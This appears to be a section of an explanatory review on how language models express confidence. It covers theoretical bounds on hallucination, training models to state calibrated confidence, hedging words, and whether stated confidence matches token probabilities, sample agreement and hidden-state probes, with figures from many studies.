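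error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Pretraining tends to make δ small, since some rescaling of the probabilities would otherwise lower the loss.

Birthdays are the standard example. Einstein's birthday appears many times in text, but a less famous person's may appear only once, in an obituary. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.005. With 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, a calibrated model must give a wrong date at least 18.0% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that would err at most 20.1% of the time in this case, so the bound is nearly tight. The bound is looser for smaller samples, and with a million examples the minimum error rate it guarantees falls to 7.7%.

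A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model is badly miscalibrated. If people write "I don't know" in 10% of such texts, D(A) is 0.10 and M(A) is 1, so δ is 0.90 and the bound is below zero. The model's log loss would be infinite whenever a text gave a date. Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models, and that later training could reduce them by teaching a model to abstain.

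Repeated sampling can expose these errors, unlike a misconception that the model repeats every time, and this difference matters for semantic confidence. A model with no information about someone's birthday, and which ignores seasonal patterns, might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. It would then be calibrated to truth as well as to text, since each date would be right about once in 365 times. The error arises when the software samples a date and presents it as an answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

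### Controlled tests of the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested these relationships by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it, on 10,000 statements that each listed a film's actors, title, director, genre and year. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%.

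An increase of only half a point per point of monofact rate is compatible with the bound, because miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns did not try to confirm the exact formula because the size of the effect varied considerably between models and datasets.

They then changed the calibration while keeping the monofact rate fixed, by giving extra weight to some training statements. In some cases, giving extra weight to about 6% of the statements halved the rate at which the model generated false ones. Giving extra weight to all the statements had no effect, because it left their relative frequencies unchanged.

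For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned two T5 models and two GPT-2 models on invented biographies, each with seven details such as a birth date and an employer. Here too, a lower monofact rate meant fewer false statements. In one experiment on the smallest T5 model, 28% of the facts appeared once. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training increased miscalibration and cut the hallucination rate by about 40%. The model's accuracy at completing a given fact stayed roughly the same, whereas it kept improving slowly without the repetition.

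Late repetition reduced hallucination in the T5 models but increased it in the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots and hallucinated 8–10% less with early repetition. The theorem allows for such differences because it shows only that a model must be miscalibrated for its hallucination rate to fall below the monofact rate, not that miscalibration will reduce errors. For example, a model that always gave the same wrong date would be miscalibrated and always wrong.

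These were small, old models trained on artificial data. Miao and Kearns also warn that repetition could make a model bring up the repeated facts too often, or weaken its ability to learn general rules.

### Recovering truth from text probabilities

Since the probability of a sentence depends on its wording and familiarity as well as on its truth, one might try to cancel out everything except truth. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, do this by computing the probability of the same claim after two prompts, one describing factual statements and the other non-factual ones. The difference between the log probabilities is the contrastive factual evidence for a claim y:

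evidence = log M(y | factual) − log M(y | non-factual).

Bayes' rule turns this into a probability that the claim is true:

P(true | y) = σ(evidence + log prior odds), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The prior odds are the ratio of true to false claims in the set under test. If a claim is twice as likely after the factual prompt and half of all claims are true, the result is 0.67. If only 10% are true, it is 0.18.

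A rare name or an awkward phrase should lower both probabilities by a similar amount and so have little effect on the difference. Srey and colleagues prove that when the errors in the two log probabilities have the same mean and the same standard deviation s, and the prior odds are right, the root-mean-square calibration error is at most

s√(1 − ρ) / (2√2),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors. The more the two errors have in common, the smaller the limit.

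They tested the method on 48,680 short true and false statements in eight languages, using base and instruction-tuned versions of 12 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table compares the method with a version of P(True) that divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

| Method and language | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, English | 0.158 | 0.231 | 0.778 |
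| Contrastive, Hindi | 0.060 | 0.248 | 0.581 |
| Contrastive, Thai | 0.064 | 0.246 | 0.601 |
| Contrastive, mean of eight languages | 0.115 | 0.241 | 0.689 |
| P(True), mean of eight languages | 0.206 | 0.269 | 0.694 |

The contrast improved calibration but not ranking, although it did rank claims better than either of its two probabilities alone, which had AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.60. The low ECE in Hindi and Thai is misleading, because the Brier scores in those languages are barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by assigning 0.50 to every claim. The method also divides the log probabilities by the number of tokens, which pulls the results towards 0.50. With ten tokens, the claim that had a probability of 0.67 would get only 0.52.

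The method also requires a rough estimate of the proportion of claims that are true. Srey and colleagues assumed half, which was about right for their data. When they made either true or false claims 90% of the total, ECE rose to as much as 0.4. Supplying the correct proportion reduced it to as little as 0.04.

Base models without a chat format ranked claims better than instruction-tuned models with one (AUROC 0.736 versus 0.652), although they were less well calibrated (ECE 0.140 versus 0.088). Pretraining on text evidently gives models information about truth. But the test used simple factual statements, not popular misconceptions. Models also learn what follows a "factual" prompt from text, where people present their misconceptions as facts, so the contrast probably can't remove errors that most writers share.

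## Confidence stated in words

When a model writes "I'm 90% sure", it generates the 90 the same way as any other token, so nothing guarantees that such answers are right 90% of the time. Pretraining on ordinary text teaches a model when people write such phrases, not how reliable its own answers are. Developers can teach a model about its own reliability by training it on text that records whether its answers were right. This greatly improves calibration on questions like those in training, but helps less on other questions and does little about errors the model makes consistently.

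### What ordinary text teaches

Suppose that people who answer geography questions on a forum and give a percentage write "90%" in 80% of cases and "50%" in the rest. A model that matches these frequencies has an average log loss of 0.50 on the percentage. A model that gives "50%" a probability of 0.9 and "90%" a probability of 0.1 has an average loss of 1.86. The first model has the lower loss even if its own answers are right only half the time, because the loss compares its percentage with the one the writer chose. The post includes the writer's answer and confidence, but not the answer the model would have given.

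A model can still learn useful things from these posts, such as which questions people find easy, but its strengths differ from theirs. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) note in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than people at arithmetic problems like 2 × 3 × 7. If it copied people's confidence, it would be underconfident on the quiz and overconfident in arithmetic.

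How often an expression occurs in text may also affect how well a model handles it. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) tested how inserting expressions of confidence into statements changed models' calibration. Inserting "possibly" improved calibration more consistently than inserting numerical phrases such as "I'm 0% confident", perhaps because numerical phrases are rarer in the training data.

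### Training text that records correctness

Log loss scores a model's confidence in its own answers if the training text consists of a question, the model's answer and a verdict on it. If the verdict is one token, "True" or "False", and answers of a certain kind are right 70% of the time, the expected loss on those verdicts is lowest when the model gives "True" a probability of 0.7. Such text is rare on the web, but anyone with an answer key can produce it by grading the model's answers.

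Lin and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to math questions. They built CalibratedMath, a set of 21 kinds of arithmetic problem, most at several levels of difficulty. GPT-3 answered the questions before the training, and those answers stayed fixed while it learned to state its confidence in them.

In one version, each training example ended with a percentage, which was GPT-3's measured accuracy on problems of the same kind and difficulty. In one example, the problem is to round 57,368 to the nearest 100. GPT-3's answer of 57,400 is correct, but the confidence is 19% because GPT-3 got only about 19% of such problems right. In the other version, each example ended with "True" or "False", depending on whether that answer was right, and the probability of "True" served as the confidence.

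The roughly 10,000 training examples covered addition, subtraction and similar problems. The researchers then tested the model separately on multiplication and division and on questions with many right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training problems but 65% on the questions with many right answers, so a calibrated model would have to be much more confident on those questions.

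| Confidence | Many right answers: Brier score | Many right answers: calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier score | Multiplication and division: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Best constant from the training set | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

On the questions with many right answers, the stated percentages were too low but much better than the alternatives. On multiplication and division, their Brier score was no better than that of a constant prediction, and their calibration error was more than twice as large. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model remained moderately calibrated on new kinds of questions, but the table clearly supports this only for the first set.

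Lin and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 was just stating low confidence when it saw large numbers. It was not, because a simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format predicted GPT-3's errors less well than its stated confidence did on both test sets. Putting 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning, which they take as tentative evidence that pretraining had already given GPT-3 information about which of its answers were likely to be right.

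### Asking a model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues obtained a similar verdict without extra training. In their method, P(True), a base model samples an answer and is then asked whether that answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the "True" option. This is a next-token probability, but the token refers to the correctness of the model's own answer, so P(True) has features of both token-level and verbalized confidence.

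The tests covered trivia, story completion, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and programming. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, the 52-billion-parameter model was reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved calibration more than ranking, so the model could already partly separate right answers from wrong ones and mainly needed to learn how often such answers are right.

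Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers written by people. Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. This makes sense because a model tends to sample answers that it rates as plausible, including wrong ones. Showing the model five of its samples before asking it to judge one of them helped considerably on tasks with short answers, but less on programming and word problems.

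Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would answer correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". The log loss on these copies is lowest when the prediction is 2/3. They read the prediction from an extra output added to the model. They also tried having the model write the prediction as a percentage, but dropped this after early experiments showed no major gains.

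P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks, where it was mostly too low. On story completion it was low for nearly every question, and its AUROC was 0.606, compared with 0.864 on trivia. Adding story completion and two other tasks to the training data raised the AUROC on story completion to 0.853.

### Hedging words

People express confidence with words like "probably" more often than with numbers like "73%". To measure how well calibrated a hedge is, someone has to assign it a probability, and the result depends on who assigns it.

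Lin and colleagues defined five levels of confidence, each covering 20 percentage points, and used the midpoint of each level as its probability. Words worked about as well as numbers. Arbitrary labels such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better than "lowest" and "low". The fine-tuned model evidently learned what each label meant from the training examples and didn't need the words' ordinary meanings.

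*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) translated phrases into probabilities using either a survey of 123 people or the model's accuracy when it used each phrase on separate questions. If a model's "almost certain" answers are right 70% of the time, the second method assigns those words a probability of 0.70 and finds no miscalibration, even though a reader who takes the phrase to mean 95% would be misled.

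Readers also differ in how they understand the same hedge, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives each hedge a distribution of probabilities instead of a single number. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 list hedging expressions. A second model then put each one into 20 sentences based on statements that nobody can verify, presumably so that confidence scores would reflect the hedge and not whether the statement is true. The researchers then collected these scores and fitted a curve to them.

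A long answer may contain dozens of claims, some hedged and some not. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band et al., 2024) defines such text as linguistically calibrated if people who read it then make calibrated forecasts of the answers to related questions. This definition doesn't require assigning a fixed probability to each hedge, because readers interpret the wording.

Human forecasts are expensive to collect, so Band and colleagues trained their model with simulated ones. The trained model's text still improved the calibration of real people's forecasts, and these forecasts were at least comparable in accuracy to those made with text from models trained for factual accuracy. The improvement carried over to scientific questions. In an automated evaluation, the model also made calibrated claims in biographies, which it had not been trained to write.

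### What models state when asked

The simplest way to have a model state its confidence is to ask for it, as Tian and colleagues did with ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2. They found that chat models' stated confidence could be better calibrated than their answer probabilities, although simple prompts still produced overconfidence.

*Confidence Bench* (2026) tests 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, which ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues wrote and kept private so that models could not train on them. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Models are instructed to give an answer and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100, and are told that 25 means a random guess among the four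 options. Each model answered every question three times.

The table shows selected results. The last column gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had always stated its own overall accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
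| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| One human tester | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%. That is a harsh standard, because someone who is nearly always wrong, and admits it, gets a good Brier score. Claude Opus 4.1 missed it, yet its confidence was informative, since it beat the constant forecast. Only three of the 15 models failed to beat the constant: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

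Larger models generally had better (lower) Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. The comparison with people is weak because it rests on one volunteer, who had a minute per question and could search the internet. Some of the supposedly unknowable questions may have contained clues. The stronger models stated about 25% confidence on these questions but were right considerably more often.

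Other tests show how much the results depend on the task. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models from different families 100 trivia questions each. The stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, though the two models made only 17 errors between them. When the researchers used equivalent prompts to ask again about the same answers, the stated confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. Under a rule that accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, rewording the prompt would have reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions.

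*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found stated confidence far less useful on the narrow task of guessing an author's age. Of six models, only Claude Fable 5 had a significant positive correlation between confidence and correctness, and it was only 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. Average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 out of 100 across the models, so a confidence score depended more on which model gave it than on whether the answer was right.

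Smaller open reasoning models use only a small part of the confidence scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics problems from three such models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers usually had one of a few high values. One possible reason is that stated confidence reflects the model's decision to answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) presents evidence that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will answer or abstain than of whether it is right.

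### Why training on percentages can produce extreme confidence

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to correct this overconfidence in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Before training, the model gave close to the maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.554. For each of 2,000 questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers and converted the number of right ones into a target confidence between 5% and 95%. Despite the title, this target is based on accuracy rather than agreement between samples, so it requires an answer key.

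Cacioli's preregistered training plan failed. To avoid training on wrong answers, it kept only the questions that the model usually got right. Nearly all of these had a confidence target of 95%, so the model learned to write 95% almost every time, and its AUROC fell to 0.509. In a follow-up that was not preregistered, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 for a control model trained on shuffled targets. However, the follow-up model answered 49.7% of questions correctly instead of 57.2%, and Cacioli ran this version only once.

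The retrained model almost always stated its confidence as 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it marked 5% and 77.1% of those it marked 95%, so it was still badly miscalibrated. Cacioli attributes the two values to the training data, where the model's ten sampled answers were either all right or all wrong for 85% of the questions.

Log loss on written percentages adds to the problem because it treats "95%" and "5%" as separate tokens and ignores the distance between them. If a model can tell only that a question's label has a 77% chance of being "95%" and is otherwise "5%", it minimizes its loss by giving "95%" a probability of 0.77. Greedy decoding then writes "95%" every time. If the model answered "True" or "False" instead, the same knowledge would produce a probability of about 0.77 for "True", which is calibrated.

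Log loss is therefore proper for predicting the label, but this makes the written number calibrated only when the model can predict the label well. Lin and colleagues gave every problem of the same kind and difficulty the same label, which made the labels predictable. In their tests with examples in the prompt, they also averaged the five most likely numbers, weighted by probability, which would give 74% in the case above. The model does not write this average itself.

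### Choosing better targets

Wang and colleagues use less extreme targets in a method called CalibSFT. For each question they sample 50 responses, and the target for each response is

c = λq + (1 − λ)z,

where q is the share of the 50 responses that are right and z is 1 if this response is right and 0 if it is wrong. They set λ to 0.5. If 60% of the responses to a question are right, the right ones get a target of 0.80 and the wrong ones 0.30, and the average target is 0.60.

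For many questions, the responses are all correct or all incorrect, so 61% of the targets would still be 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore select the same number of responses for each target value. The model learns to state its confidence from all of these responses, but it learns the reasoning and answers only from the correct ones, so it doesn't imitate its own mistakes.

The average target provably equals the model's chance of answering the question correctly, so a proper score applied to the number would still favour that chance. But CalibSFT applies log loss to the number's tokens, which trains the model to reproduce the distribution of targets rather than their average. Suppose the target is 80% for 60% of the answers to a question and 30% for the rest. If the model could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and the selection step did not change these proportions, it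 would learn to write 80% on 60% of its answers and 30% on the others, although both groups would be right 60% of the time.

Wang and colleagues used CalibSFT to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, then tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others covering trivia, reading and general reasoning. Average ECE fell from 0.344 to 0.142 on mathematics and from 0.469 to 0.255 on the other benchmarks. AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.799 on mathematics but fell from 0.657 to 0.612 on the others. This means that outside mathematics, the model became less overconfident overall but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers intend CalibSFT mainly as preparation for reinforcement learning that rewards calibrated confidence.

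In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several targets for stated confidence. They sampled reasoning and answers to trivia questions from Qwen3-14B, replaced the confidence stated in each sample with a target, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited samples. One target came from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's hidden state just before the answer to predict whether the answer will be right. The table shows results on new trivia questions and on three other sets of factual questions.

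| Target for the stated confidence | ECE, trivia | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Measured accuracy on the question | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Share of samples with the same answer | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Probe's score for the response | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe's average score for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

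Measured accuracy was a better estimate than the probe's score of how often the model answered a question correctly, but it was a worse training target. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to reproduce the probe's score because the score depends only on information in the model's hidden states. Measured accuracy also varies for reasons those states don't encode, and the model can only memorise that variation question by question. This fits the argument about predictable labels.

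They also tested ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains the final confidence on a version of the Brier score, which does account for the distance between numbers. ConfTuner had the best AUROC on the other sets, 0.815, with an ECE of 0.125. But it changed only the final number, and about 22% of responses also stated a confidence during the reasoning. In 28% of these, the two figures differed by more than 20 points. After training on the probe's scores, they differed this much in only 0.1% of cases, because Xi and colleagues had rewritten both figures and discarded examples whose wording no longer fitted.

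### What the trained confidence tracks

None of these targets solved the problem of consistent errors. In a further test on multiple-choice questions, Xi and colleagues looked at cases where the model chose the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options. Every source of confidence they tried still gave these wrong answers an average confidence between 0.65 and 0.89.

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering, their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They defined accuracy as the probability that the original model assigned to the correct option. After training, they read the confidence directly from the model's internal state, so the results show what a model can learn about its own accuracy, not what confidence it would state in words.

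They compared this confidence with accuracy and with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − entropy over the options / log(number of options).

A model that assigns a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three has a consistency of 0.88 but an accuracy of 0.01.

The trained confidence had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics absent from the training data. The percentages the models wrote before training had a correlation of 0.04, though confidence was measured differently for the two figures. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the confidence followed accuracy. For one Qwen model, its correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from new specialties, the correlation was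 higher with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81).

Yax and colleagues found the same pattern for individual questions. Confidence followed consistency more closely the less a question resembled the training data. They argue that a model can detect how concentrated its probabilities are on any question, but has to learn from examples how often it is right on a particular topic. On the medical questions, the Qwen model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing. Yet on many of them it consistently chose the same wrong option, so its actual accuracy was close to zero.

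## Whether the three kinds of confidence agree on the same answers

Token probabilities, agreement between samples and stated confidence often differ for the same answer, and which one looks best can depend on the prompt researchers use. Even if all three measures agree, the answer may be wrong, because a model can give a wrong answer high token probabilities, repeat it in every sample and state high confidence in it.

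### Faithfulness and calibration

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that stated confidence mixes two questions: whether the model is internally uncertain, and whether its words express that uncertainty accurately. Comparing stated confidence with accuracy tests its calibration, while comparing it with the model's answer distribution or another internal signal tests its faithfulness.

A model's stated confidence can be calibrated without being faithful to how often its samples agree. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them, 90% of its samples agree with its answer, and 45 of the answers are right. On the other 50, only 30% of its samples agree, and 15 answers are right. If the model writes "60% sure" every time, its stated confidence is calibrated, because 60 of the 100 answers are right. But each statement is 30 percentage points away from the share of samples that agree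 with the answer.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, imagine a model that has learned falsehoods from conspiracy channels. If it produces the same false answers in 95% of its samples and gives them 95% confidence, its stated confidence is faithful to its samples but badly miscalibrated. To become calibrated, it would have to hedge claims on which its samples hardly ever differ, which they argue would misrepresent its internal state.

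If a model always states the exact probability it assigns to its answer's meaning, its stated confidence is miscalibrated whenever those probabilities are.

Yona and colleagues score a response by

faithfulness = 1 − average over assertions of |decisiveness − confidence|.

Confidence is the share of resampled answers that don't contradict the assertion. This is a looser test than two-way entailment, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" count as agreeing. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the assertion from its wording alone, as estimated by a second language model. In the Australian example, "I'm 90% sure it's Sydney" has a decisiveness of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.35, so it scores 1 − |0.90 − 0.35| = 0.45. "It's Sydney, but I'm only 35% sure" would score 1, even though the answer is wrong.

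One study tested five GPT and Gemini models on two sets of factual questions, sampling 20 extra answers per question. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, even when their sampled answers conflicted. When asked to express uncertainty, they hedged some answers, but often ones that the samples supported, and they left many doubtful answers unhedged.

Yona and colleagues compare models by averaging faithfulness evenly over all levels of confidence. The models scored between 0.51 and 0.70, and the paper treats 0.5 as the baseline for a model whose decisiveness doesn't depend on its confidence. A model that always sounds certain would score 0.5, since its faithfulness at confidence v is v. But a model that expressed 50% confidence in every answer would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75. A score of 0.70 therefore doesn't show that a model's hedges follow its confidence. Correlations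 between decisiveness and confidence are more informative.

### How closely words follow internal signals

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 open models on eight tasks with a fixed list of options. They compared the confidence a model stated, from 0 to 10, with the probability it gave its chosen option. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135.

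Averaging both measures over whole tasks raised the correlation to 0.48, but mostly because instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on both. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation was −0.005. Such averages can therefore suggest an agreement that wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

The instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was slightly more faithful to their option probabilities than the base models' was (a correlation of 0.172 versus 0.118, a difference that could be chance), but it was clearly worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.287 versus 0.191). On one task, which involved humorous misspellings of names, stated confidence and option probabilities were strongly correlated although accuracy was low. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both may have reflected how familiar the names looked.

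A model's stated confidence also depends on the answer format. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain scenarios when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it had to choose a number.

These comparisons may impose human meanings on a model's hedges. A model could use "perhaps" for answers it nearly always repeats, and someone who knew this could still interpret the word correctly. Liu and Cohan tested this possibility in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026). For each model and set of questions, they defined a hedge's meaning as the average agreement between samples for the sentences that contained it.

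The hedges' meanings predicted the model's confidence in new sentences from the same set with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16. On other sets, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. Low errors can be misleading because the hedges had similar meanings. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error within a set, but its hedges were among the least distinct. Most models seemed to rank their hedges fairly consistently across tasks, partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. Without that marker, the rank correlation for one Qwen model fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

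Prompting can make some models' hedges more faithful. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets and found that established methods for calibrating confidence to accuracy could make hedges less faithful. Instructions to reflect on internal confidence before answering improved faithfulness by up to 61%. But *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) found that similar prompts had almost no effect on the faithfulness of reasoning models on average, although accuracy improved.

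Gani and colleagues also come closest to measuring all three kinds of confidence on the same text. They divided each reasoning trace (the working a model writes before its answer) into steps and had another model rate how decisive each step sounded. They compared these ratings with a measure based on token probabilities and with the share of ten resampled continuations that were consistent with the step. A third measure combined token probabilities with hidden states.

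Across whole traces, decisiveness had an average rank correlation of 0.63 with the token measure but only 0.10 with agreement between samples. The models' words therefore seem to follow their confidence fairly well when confidence is measured from tokens but hardly at all when it is measured by resampling, so faithfulness is always relative to the internal signal used.

### The same answers in three contexts

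An internal signal can change depending on how researchers read it. Kim and Kang showed this by keeping each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed while changing the text in front of the answer. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations with 734 to 1,155 questions each.

A single prompt asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities in three contexts:

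- after the bare question, with the prompt ending in "Answer:"
- after the question alone, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply
- after the full prompt that had produced the answer, with "Guess:" at the start of the reply

| Confidence in the same answers | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
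| Token, original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Token confidence has almost the same mean ECE in all three contexts because large changes in opposite directions cancel out in the mean. The gap in ECE between stated and token confidence averaged 0.304 after the bare question, and it changed by an average of 0.287 between the bare question and the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, this change of context reversed which signal was better calibrated, and in all eight the 95% intervals excluded a tie in both contexts.

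Which prompt gave better-calibrated token scores depended on accuracy. The original prompt did better in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those below. The average token score was 0.732 with the original prompt, where it was too high in all 20 combinations, and 0.149 after the bare question, where it was usually too low. If a model is right half the time, a score of 0.73 is off by 0.23 and a score of 0.15 is off by 0.35. If it is right 30% of the time, the lower score is closer.

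Ranking changed more consistently. Token confidence had a higher AUROC with the original prompt in all 20 combinations, and its average AUROC rose above that of stated confidence. A simple rescaling of the scores can't explain this.

Most of the change came from telling the model to give only a short guess. Adding this instruction to the question raised the average token score from 0.185 to 0.562, whereas asking for a probability had little effect on the ranking. The instruction probably matters because a chat model often replies to a bare question with a full sentence, so the single word "Canberra" gets a low probability even if the model nearly always names Canberra. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation, since calibration changed little for four of the five models when both prompts asked for just the letter of the answer.

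The effect was at least as large in four bigger models with up to 72 billion parameters, but about half as large in base models. The study covers only short answers in English, which a program graded by matching strings.

Kim and Kang also replaced the model's answer with other answers and had the model state its confidence in each. Its confidence was only 0.056 higher for correct answers than for plausible wrong answers from another model. On trivia questions, writing a correct answer in the dataset's standard form instead of as a listed alias raised confidence by 0.114. The choice between two correct names could therefore affect confidence more than whether the answer was correct.

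### Why earlier comparisons conflict

Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than answer probabilities estimated from ten samples. Ni and colleagues (2024) preferred token probabilities for less common questions, but measured them with a prompt that also asked the model how certain it was. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that agreement between samples did better than stated confidence. These results don't necessarily conflict, because each study compared stated confidence with a different measure.

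Kim and Kang reviewed 15 comparisons from 12 published studies, including these three. Only 11 specified the context in which they measured the answer's probability, and about half of those used prompts that asked for confidence. The studies also used different models and questions, so the review doesn't prove that context caused the conflicts, but the experiment shows that context alone can reverse a result.

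A fair comparison has to use the same question, answer and correctness label for every signal. Some researchers have instead computed the token probability of the reference answer rather than the model's own. In Kim and Kang's tests, this substitution lowered the average score in the original prompt from 0.732 to 0.273. Semantic confidence likewise has to be the share of samples that agree with the answer being tested, even if they are not the largest group.

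The grading rule also has to stay the same. Requiring an exact match with the reference changed the ECE gap by 0.181 after the bare question but by only 0.005 in the original prompt. Since no context is neutral, Kim and Kang recommend publishing the full prompt and reading token confidence in the context where it will be used. A correction fitted in one context doesn't carry over to another. When they applied a flexible curve fitted in a different context, the Brier score was 0.12 to 0.15 worse than with a curve fitted in the context where it was applied.

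### Separate directions inside the model

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for the source of the mismatch in the model's hidden states. They trained two linear probes, each of which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. One probe predicted how often the model answered a question correctly in 50 attempts. The other predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

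Both probes worked on new questions. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, one explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and the other up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. But their directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains information about its accuracy that isn't used in producing its stated confidence.

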